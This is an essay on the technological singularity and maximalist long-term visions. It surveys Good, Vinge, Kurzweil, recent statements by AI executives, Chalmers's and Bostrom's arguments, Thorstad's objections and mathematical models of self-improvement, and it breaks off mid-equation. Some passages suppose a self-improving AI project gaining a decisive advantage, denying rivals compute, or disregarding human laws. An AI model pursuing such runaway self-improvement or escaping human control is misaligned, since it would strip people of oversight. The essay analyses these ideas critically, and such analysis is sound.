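# The technological singularity and maximalist visions of the long-term future

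## What the visions claim

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines surpass human intelligence and technology then changes faster than people can control or foresee. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the earliest versions of the idea. Futurists, philosophers and the heads of AI companies have since attached larger hopes to it, such as an economy that grows many times faster than today's, an end to ageing and scarcity, and a civilisation that spreads from Earth to other stars. Some people expect all of this. Others expect machines to surpass human intelligence but fear them, and still others think AI will transform research while daily life changes slowly.

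### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The central argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good opened the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building one early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

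Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made "singularity" the popular name for the event. In a 1983 essay he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who doubts that this will happen, quotes the passage in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Ten years after the essay, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) combined his prediction with Good's argument. He wrote that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will speed up and will include creating still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and predicted that shortly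 afterwards "the human era will be ended".

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, computer interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought the interface route was probably much easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He also distinguished a mind that merely runs faster than a human one ("weak superhumanity") from a mind of a better kind ("strong superhumanity"), and asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

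The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil centres his vision of the future on a merger of humans and machines. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI around 2029 and, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) summarises it in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. Kurzweil expects the human era to continue through this merger, whereas Vinge expected it to end. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil says that people put language and purpose into machines, and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are". On this view, no rival species takes over, because the machines are part of us. In the same feature, the philosopher Susan Schneider objects that someone who changes that much may not survive as the same person.

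### Three meanings of "singularity"

These writers use one word for at least three things, and a good deal of argument at cross purposes follows from that.

The first meaning of "singularity" is Good's intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence accelerates rapidly because machines improve machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use the two terms interchangeably for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly quickly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

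The second is a limit on prediction. Vinge called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This limit may hold only in part. One contributor to the online debate *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* replied that people might draw some simple conclusions about how posthuman minds will behave, perhaps from principles of selection and evolution, without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

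The third meaning is the oldest. In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, said that ever accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In Ulam's account, von Neumann did not mention superhuman machines. As Vinge noticed, he seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress that kept accelerating.

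The three visions do not fit together well, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007. Kurzweil extends present trends past the date when Vinge thinks forecasting stops working. If technology improves exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, no date is special, because the curve has the same shape from every point. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense would depart from such a curve.

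### What the people who build AI now say

For most of its history the singularity was a subject for novelists and a few academics, but in June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Researchers were already using AI tools to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. He granted that researchers' use of AI tools was not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided. The rest of the essay is oddly calm. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, and he described the whole transition as "one smooth curve". By July 2026 he had dropped the qualifications and said, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

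In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collected similar remarks from his competitors. Elon Musk had been making the same claim since January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, preferred the phrase "the AI exponential". Axios added that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing.

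Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said "The singularity is here" at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Bangkok, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) dates the lecture to 17 October 2026. He meant a loop in which AI helps scientists make discoveries, and the discoveries make better AI possible. He is unlikely to have meant that AI research already runs without people, given a forecast he had made earlier that year. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he put the odds of a system training a more powerful successor with no human involved at roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028.

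On 22 November 2026, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and added "Welcome to the Singularity", according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. He was responding to a claim by an Anthropic mathematician to have worked with the company's AI system Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the proof as still unverified. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, replied that the world apparently had superintelligence but still no car that could drive itself in all conditions.

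"The singularity has begun" can mean a gradual curve, a feedback loop in science or a very high level of ability in mathematics. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, would not count any of these as the singularity unless AI could also set its own goals and sustain itself.

Most of the people making these statements run or own companies whose value depends on the claim. But they also see unreleased systems before anyone else does, and salesmanship does not explain everything they say. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, for example, Altman rejects a gradual handover of control to AI, saying "I don't want to be a Labrador." Academics have raised the concern too. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that in September 2026 the academic AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in a paper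 warning that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. All this is good evidence that informed people take the idea seriously, but it does not show whether the feedback has started to accelerate.

### Training, compute and algorithmic efficiency

Current AI systems are mostly neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs fall short of a target, shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the shortfall, and repeats this over an enormous amount of data. Compute means the computing hardware, or the amount of calculation, that developers use to train a system, run it and try out new ideas.

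Developers can get a better system by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency measures the second. If a new training method reaches the same test score with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. A better algorithm can run immediately on existing chips, whereas adding chips requires factories, power stations and time. Many writers therefore single out a software intelligence explosion, which would be driven by better algorithms, data and code while the stock of hardware stayed fixed. Hardware would still matter, because researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips.

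### Technological maturity and the long future

The cosmic part of the visions comes more from moral philosophy than from computing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "technological maturity" to mean having close to the greatest possible economic productivity and control over nature. A civilisation at that stage could presumably use the matter and energy of many stars, and support far more life than Earth ever will. If those later lives count morally, a great deal seems to depend on whether civilisation reaches technological maturity and in what state.

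Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the long-term future are the most important feature of our most important choices. Maximalists add that civilisation should use as much of the reachable universe as it can to create as much value as it can.

Many longtermists do not hold the maximalist view. A longtermist can work to prevent human extinction because a few million more years on Earth would be well worth having. Another might care about the far future mainly to prevent suffering, and so be wary of large-scale expansion into space. Others want to keep options open so that later generations, who may know more, can decide whether to expand.

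### Five claims

Advocates often tell the story in one breath. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, passes within a single sentence from an AI system that develops its own successor to a process that "would utterly transform the economy and the broader world". The full vision, cosmic part included, needs five claims:

1. AI can take over AI research.
2. The feedback then accelerates, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner.
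3. This transforms the wider economy and the rest of technology.
4. Physics permits expansion on a cosmic scale.
5. Such a future is good, and bringing it about is worth priority.

Each of the five claims can be true while the next is false. Someone who thinks each claim is 80 percent likely if the earlier ones are true should give all five about a one in three chance of being true (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

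Klainerman doubts the first claim. He grants that AI systems already improve parts of their own machinery. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve proposes better algorithms, including some that help train its underlying language model. But people supply the objectives, and he expects the new ideas behind major advances to keep coming from people. He compares the situation to that of biologists, who can make many components of a living cell but can't assemble a cell that lives. The comparison describes a gap fairly, but it gives no reason why the gap must be permanent.

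Even if AI systems do all AI research, progress will not necessarily accelerate. Suppose each generation of systems works twice as fast as the one before, but each improvement takes three times as much work as the last. If the first step takes twelve months, the second takes eighteen and the third twenty-seven, so research slows down even though it is fully automated. If each improvement took only one and a half times as much work as the last, the second step would take nine months and the third less than seven. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not include an estimate of how fast the difficulty grows.

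An explosion inside the laboratories might not change the world outside much for some time. Companies have to reorganise their work, Axios notes, and workers have to decide when to trust the new systems. Machines may also remain clumsy in the physical world even if a system excels at mathematics, as LeCun's remark about cars suggests. Altman would reply that robots could build more robots and the factories for them, which he thinks is not far off. Claims about the size of the transformation also vary widely. In the extreme scenario that Clark presented in Bangkok, American output rises from just over $30 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, or around 9 percent a year. That would be astonishing for a rich country, but it is far below the 30 percent annual growth in world output that economists in this debate call explosive.

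The fourth claim is somewhat independent of the others. An economy transformed by AI could remain confined to one solar system if other stars were too far away for its probes to reach. If physics does allow expansion, a civilisation without self-improving AI might still manage it over millions of years. Altman imagines going from solving high-energy physics one year to "beginning space colonization the next year", but he is describing the speed of progress and a first step that is very small compared with expansion between stars.

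Being able to fill a galaxy does not make it good to do so. Vinge thought the singularity was almost unavoidable, but he counted the physical extinction of the human race among its possible outcomes and suspected that there were worse ones. The fifth claim also has two parts, since a vast and happy civilisation might be good even if people alive now have stronger duties to one another than to bring it about.

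## Philosophical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good set out his argument for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences, and academic philosophers mostly ignored it for the next forty years. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, thought it deserved more attention. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) restates the argument as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. The most thorough reply since then comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the argument's assumption about growth.

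### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

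The conclusion is that there will be superintelligence. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is slow by the standards of this debate. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban, or reluctance.

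Chalmers has two reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey physical laws, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain would not really understand anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system with superhuman output would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

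Chalmers later gave the evolutionary reason a secondary role in his reply to 26 commentaries, which has the same main title, *The Singularity*. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that observers can make this inference only on planets where evolution produced intelligence. Our existence is therefore weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

Whether AI+ follows depends on how people build the first human-level system. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that improving the process does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Designers can nearly always improve programs and learning algorithms, however, and Chalmers expects at least one improvable method to work if AI is possible.

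The step to superintelligence uses Good's idea and assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its creators, the thesis implies that it can design a system at least 10 percent better than the best they could design, which is the AI+ itself. Its successor can do the same. After 49 generations, the latest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers (1.1^49 ≈ 107).

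Without the thesis, the chain can level off. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 percent gain that leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The gains continue forever, but their total never exceeds about 21 percent.

Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He observes that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have designed a computer, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater design ability. Both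 criticisms seem right. Chalmers said that the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was a little disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it.

A teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley illustrated the same gap with a parody. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, presumably because students' brains limit what better teaching can achieve. Advocates of an intelligence explosion need a reason to think that AI design has no comparable limit nearby. One reason is that an AI designer, unlike a teacher, can change the student's brain, but this makes proportionality only possible, not likely.

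Chalmers thought that if anything stopped an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be a decision by people or machines not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not prevent the research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats the same process as a matter of rates. His formula, as Thorstad presents it, is:

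rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. The formula is close to being true by definition, so any prediction has to come from assumptions about the two quantities.

Suppose the system does its own design work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom considers a case in which recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that each gain makes the next one easier. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to I² and reaches infinity in a finite time.

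In his worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, multiplies a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. One can reproduce these figures by assuming that people alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, that the system initially contributes as much effort as they do, and that their effort stays constant while the system's grows in proportion to its intelligence. These assumptions give dI/dt = cI(1 + I), starting from I = 1, with c set by the 18-month doubling.

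Bostrom bases his assumption of falling recalcitrance on the history of computing systems, which he says have doubled in capacity about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, since keeping up the pace of chip improvement took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Doubling hardware capacity is also not the same as doubling intelligence. This is a serious error in Bostrom's case, and without the historical support, his 18-month curve only illustrates what the formula can produce.

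Bostrom also lists ways recalcitrance might be low for a while. Engineers could simplify the first brain emulation, feed a system the whole Library of Congress, or buy more hardware. Thorstad finds all of these plausible but thinks none is enough for a sustained explosion. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has benefited from it only to a limited extent, though the comparison is not quite fair because no individual has read all of it. Bostrom's remaining suggestions are that only one software insight might be missing, or that a system might cross some threshold of general reasoning and then start improving itself. Thorstad says that these restate the hope without giving evidence for it.

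### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may reach the human level. He objects to the claim that self-improving systems will then *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, because even exponential growth may be too slow. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. If intelligence doubles every two years, it takes twenty years. But twenty years is fast enough for Chalmers, whose "soon after" allows decades. Thorstad therefore attacks a stronger claim than Chalmers defends, and some of his objections succeed only against that stronger claim.

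He first argues that growth accelerating across many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary prediction, so it should start with a low probability and needs strong evidence to raise it. He cites world population as a cautionary example. It grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations instead projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

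Advocates can answer that the human population never came near infinity but is still projected to reach almost seven times its 1900 level of 1.6 billion. They can also say that sceptics are making a prediction too, and that it would be surprising for research to continue at its old pace if machines replaced human researchers. Philosophical arguments alone still cannot meet Thorstad's demand for evidence, so they do not justify confidence in a runaway explosion. The subject is nonetheless worth studying, and Chalmers suggests that even a 1 percent chance of an explosion in the next century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it.

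Thorstad's second objection is that ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The slow fish near the surface are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. New drugs and better crops have become more expensive to develop in the same way. Thorstad concedes that AI researchers would help a little, since they can remember everything and need no years of schooling, but he says the difficulty lies in the problem and would remain whoever did the research.

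I think he is right, and the proportionality thesis almost certainly fails eventually. But the force of the objection depends on how soon. If Chalmers's series starts with a 10 percent gain and each gain is 95 percent as large as the one before, instead of half as large, the total approaches about seven times the starting level. If each is 99 percent as large, it approaches about 17,000 times. Returns diminish at every step in all of these cases. Research effort could also grow quickly, because people can copy an AI researcher far faster than they can raise and educate a human one, and a large enough increase in effort can more than offset the growing difficulty. Falling research productivity is therefore a strong objection to growth without end, but it remains an incomplete objection to a large acceleration until someone measures how fast effort and difficulty grow.

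His third worry is bottlenecks. If a process has ten parts that take equal time and engineers speed up nine of them without limit, the tenth still takes as long as before, so the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Many parts of AI research may be hard to speed up, including chip factories, power supplies and algorithms that are already close to the best possible.

Yudkowsky answered a similar point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he founded. He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have to share ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might then speed up only fiftyfold, because experiments would hold them back. He also argued that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy did not stop growing when some medieval input ran short. The fiftyfold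 figure has no data behind it, but the reasoning is sound. Thorstad writes in one place that a bottleneck slows growth and in another that a single bottleneck would "halt" an explosion, but his arithmetic supports only the first claim. A tenfold acceleration of AI research would still be enormous. The objection does rule out the assumption that a thousandfold gain in thinking speed gives a thousandfold gain in progress.

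Thorstad's fourth objection is that physical limits will stop the growth. The best chips have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, they overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and new factories cost billions. Exponential processes in nature end when they run into limits like these. Everyone in the debate accepts this, including Chalmers, who says that the laws of physics rule out an infinite explosion. But he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits of intelligence, because evolution produced them only recently and did not select for maximum intelligence. Yudkowsky calls the mistake of treating finite growth as safe "bounded, therefore harmless", and notes that a supernova is dangerous even though its heat is finite. These replies succeed, because Thorstad gives no reason to think growth would end close to the human level, and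 better software could improve systems for some time on existing chips.

The last objection is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to the resources behind it. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it, exponential growth in intelligence would need resources to grow faster than exponentially.

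Part of this result comes from the choice of scale. In chess ratings, for example, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one at any level, so a player whose rating rises steadily has exponentially improving odds against a fixed opponent. Chalmers had already noticed that switching to a logarithmic measure can make an explosion appear or disappear. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci raised a version of this problem after hearing Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complaining in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but "as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse" does not provide a unit of measurement.

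A better test would measure how much faster a system can do AI research when its abilities improve, because the feedback loop depends on that rate. Thorstad's evidence doesn't show this, but it does show that we can't infer proportionally smarter machines from faster chips, as people often do. He can also reasonably ask advocates of an intelligence explosion for a measure that grows as their argument requires.

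Most of these replies defend a large but finite acceleration, which requires much weaker premises than unbounded growth. Chalmers points out that the proportionality thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He adds that speed and numbers could bring a system close to superintelligence even if the thesis failed. A being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond us, even if none of its individual thoughts were cleverer than theirs. More modestly, a thousand copies of a human-level researcher running at a hundred times human speed would do 100,000 researcher-years of thinking every year. They would not get 100,000 years' worth of experiments, so bottlenecks remain the most serious of the five objections to this weaker claim.

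### Intelligence as something social

Other critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity that could explode. François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence is always skill at particular problems in particular surroundings. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that a gifted child born ten thousand years ago would have had a language of only a few thousand words and nothing to read. In his view, most of what we call human intelligence is outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions. He thought that civilisation as a whole may build superhuman AI, but that a single such AI, like a single human, could not build something more intelligent than itself.

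Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that almost all of those problems have no pattern in them, whereas the real world does. He gave the example of a rule for predicting a possibly biased coin, which puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. The rule's estimate soon approaches the coin's true bias, but it stays near one half if heads and tails strictly alternate. A person would notice the alternation, and so has a more general ability than the rule in any world where such patterns occur. Similarly, humans evolved for particular surroundings on Earth, as octopuses did, but only humans have walked on the Moon.

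The theorem therefore doesn't support Chollet's argument, but his point about culture is better. Yudkowsky's main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no human games of Go, played against itself for three days and surpassed what human players had learned over centuries. But Go has exact rules, and a program can quickly play millions of games against itself. An AI testing a new training method has to train a model and wait for the result. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without accumulated culture, but it remains open whether a machine could do so in science.

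In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) develop the social view with newer evidence. All three belong to a research team at Google. They call the idea of a single mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the whole system did for the economy, so in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

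Evans and colleagues draw their AI evidence from reasoning models, language models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In an earlier experiment with two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, they found passages in which different perspectives question, check and correct one another. They report that accuracy on hard problems depended on this conversational pattern, which they tested by deliberately strengthening it. The pattern emerged even though developers had rewarded the models only for right answers. Evans and colleagues conclude that future progress will come from societies of people and AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city".

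This is a good argument against picturing a lone genius in a box, but a much weaker one against acceleration. If one model can contain a whole debate, then social reasoning doesn't require many separate minds, let alone human ones. Agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results, as Evans and colleagues describe, could also enlarge their society far faster than any human city has grown. Yudkowsky said in 2017 that it makes little practical difference whether one pictures a hundred agents or a single one, provided that together they pursue goals coherently. Evans and colleagues themselves write that an intelligence explosion "is already here". Their view does matter for the role of people. If human judgment stays essential to these mixed societies of people and AI agents, human speed becomes one of the bottlenecks, but Evans and colleagues don't show that people must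 stay involved, only assert that they will.

Chalmers anticipated the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity. He says his argument still works if at least one ability reinforces itself, such as programming, and other abilities we care about improve along with it. A system that is better at programming can write a system that is better still. Chalmers leaves open whether it would also become better at diplomacy or at bringing about happiness, and he seems right to treat that as a separate question. Without a single scale of intelligence, the argument is narrower, since an explosion might be confined to a few technical fields, but the reasoning about feedback still holds.

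### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the runaway project

An intelligence explosion might put one project far ahead of all others. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could go from unremarkable to dominant before anyone caught up, because a system that improves itself can use each improvement to help make the next. Hanson expected progress to come from many modest innovations. Firms would buy, copy and adapt them from one another, so the whole economy would speed up together and no small project would take over the world.

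In his reply to Chollet, a later version of his case, Yudkowsky cites a 1999 game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. He infers that human minds combine badly because they can communicate only through slow speech and writing, so one better mind can beat a great many slightly worse ones. He adds that a system able to design its own biological machinery would no longer need most of what the human economy produces. The chess game supports him less than he suggests, because an AI project, unlike a chess player, has to buy chips and electricity from the opposing side, at least until it has the machinery he describes.

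In a commentary on Chalmers, Hanson argued that superintelligence would eventually arrive even without self-improving machines, because average IQ scores rise by about three points a decade and culture adds further gains. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in three centuries, far less than the difference between a mouse and a human. He accepted that cultural growth is more powerful, but said Hanson gave no reason to expect it to produce in centuries what had previously taken about 100,000 years.

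How far a leader pulls ahead depends heavily on the shape of the growth curve. If every project's ability doubles every 18 months, a project with a one-month lead stays about 4 percent ahead. On Bostrom's curve, the same one-month lead starts as an advantage of about 8 percent, but by the time the leader has improved a thousandfold, it is some forty times as capable as its rival. Steady growth can also produce a wide gap if it is fast enough. If ability doubles every month, a project with a six-month lead is 64 times as capable as its rival.

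Bostrom expected a takeoff to last from minutes to a few years, and concluded that one project would probably gain a decisive advantage. Thorstad's criticism of the growth assumptions therefore supports Hanson's position, since a slower takeoff gives competitors time to respond. Any leakage of ideas also supports it, because a rival who can copy the leader's discoveries is never a full month behind. Neither point rules out Yudkowsky's scenario, because a project could keep its methods secret or use an early lead to deny its rivals the chips they need.

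Hanson also thought people could manage their relations with advanced AI through contracts and law, as older generations do with younger ones. Chalmers doubted this. A young worker and a pensioner have roughly comparable powers and are subject to the same courts, whereas a superintelligent system might want nothing that humans could offer and have little reason to respect human laws.

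## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Bostrom's curve and Chalmers's chain of 10 percent gains both depend on how much each improvement helps with the next. Mathematical models turn that dependence into an equation and work out when progress speeds up, slows down or runs off to infinity. The simplest one uses a single quantity, A, for the capability of AI systems:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left-hand side is the rate at which A grows, k sets the overall pace, and p sets the strength of the feedback. If p is 0, A gains the same amount every year. If p is 1, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. For any p, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so doublings get slower when p is below 1 and quicker when p is above 1. At p = 2, Bostrom's case of falling recalcitrance, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the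 next ones take 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. This is singular growth, and in this equation every p above 1 produces it.

The singularity can be a long way off. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), a note that followed a discussion with Vinge and Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec writes the exponent as (n+1)/n, with k = 1 and A starting at 1. The solution is (n/(n−t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. With an exponent of 1.01, that happens at t = 100. After one unit of time, A is 2.73, compared with 2.72 under ordinary exponential growth, a difference too small for any real measurement of AI to detect.

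Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on AI governance, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he explains that people who use these equations usually claim only that the equations fit part of the path better than an exponential does. Because the curve is so steep, that part could last only a short time and still cover a vast range of capability.

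### When AI supplies the researchers

Choosing a value for the exponent p requires a model of how research works. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as it did for decades under Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, speed follows the equation with p = 2 and becomes infinite.

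Hal Finney, a programmer who had derived something similar, thought the assumption was wrong. In a message that Hanson quotes in *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), Finney says that knowledge is unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns will diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people will waste some effort.

The economist Charles Jones had already put both problems into an equation in 1995, in a model of technological progress:

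dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed workforce adds the same amount to A every year, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. For any β above zero, technology can sustain exponential growth only if the number of researchers also grows exponentially. If that number rises by 4 percent a year, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, technology's growth rate settles at about 2 percent a year (λ/β times 4).

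Several recent papers adapt the model to AI by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency. If C is the compute available for research and AI systems do all the work, the research workforce is L = CA. When efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

When C is fixed, this equation reduces to the first one, with p = 1 + λ − β. A gain in efficiency speeds up research by enlarging the workforce, an effect measured by λ, but also slows it down because fewer easy ideas remain, an effect measured by β. Growth is super-exponential when λ is larger than β, that is, when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

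Suppose λ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If β is 1, so r is 0.7, the next three doublings take about 15, 18 and 22 months. If β is 0.5, so r is 1.4, the next three take about 10, 9 and 8 months, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes a little under eight years.

The letter r has two meanings in this literature. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the ratio λ/β, whereas Ord uses it for the exponent p. The difference is easy to miss because the two quantities cross 1 together, but otherwise they generally differ. In the example above, when λ/β is 1.4, p is 1.2, since p = 1 + β(λ/β − 1). Mistaking 1.4 for the exponent would put the singularity about four years away instead of nearly eight.

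In the AI version of Jones's model, the amount of research labour grows explosively, but the researchers never become more intelligent. Ord therefore regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. The model does omit this possibility, but it also omits obstacles. It has no separate term for training data or for the compute that experiments need, so it hardly captures Thorstad's bottlenecks. A value of r above 1 makes growth accelerate only if those other inputs keep up.

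### Super-exponential growth that never reaches infinity

When growth follows a power of A, it is either exponential, slower than exponential, or singular. Ord shows that this sharp division comes from using a power of A. He replaces kA^p with any function f(A) that stays positive:

dA/dt = f(A)

The time needed for a small gain dA is dA divided by the rate f(A). Adding up those times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

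t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

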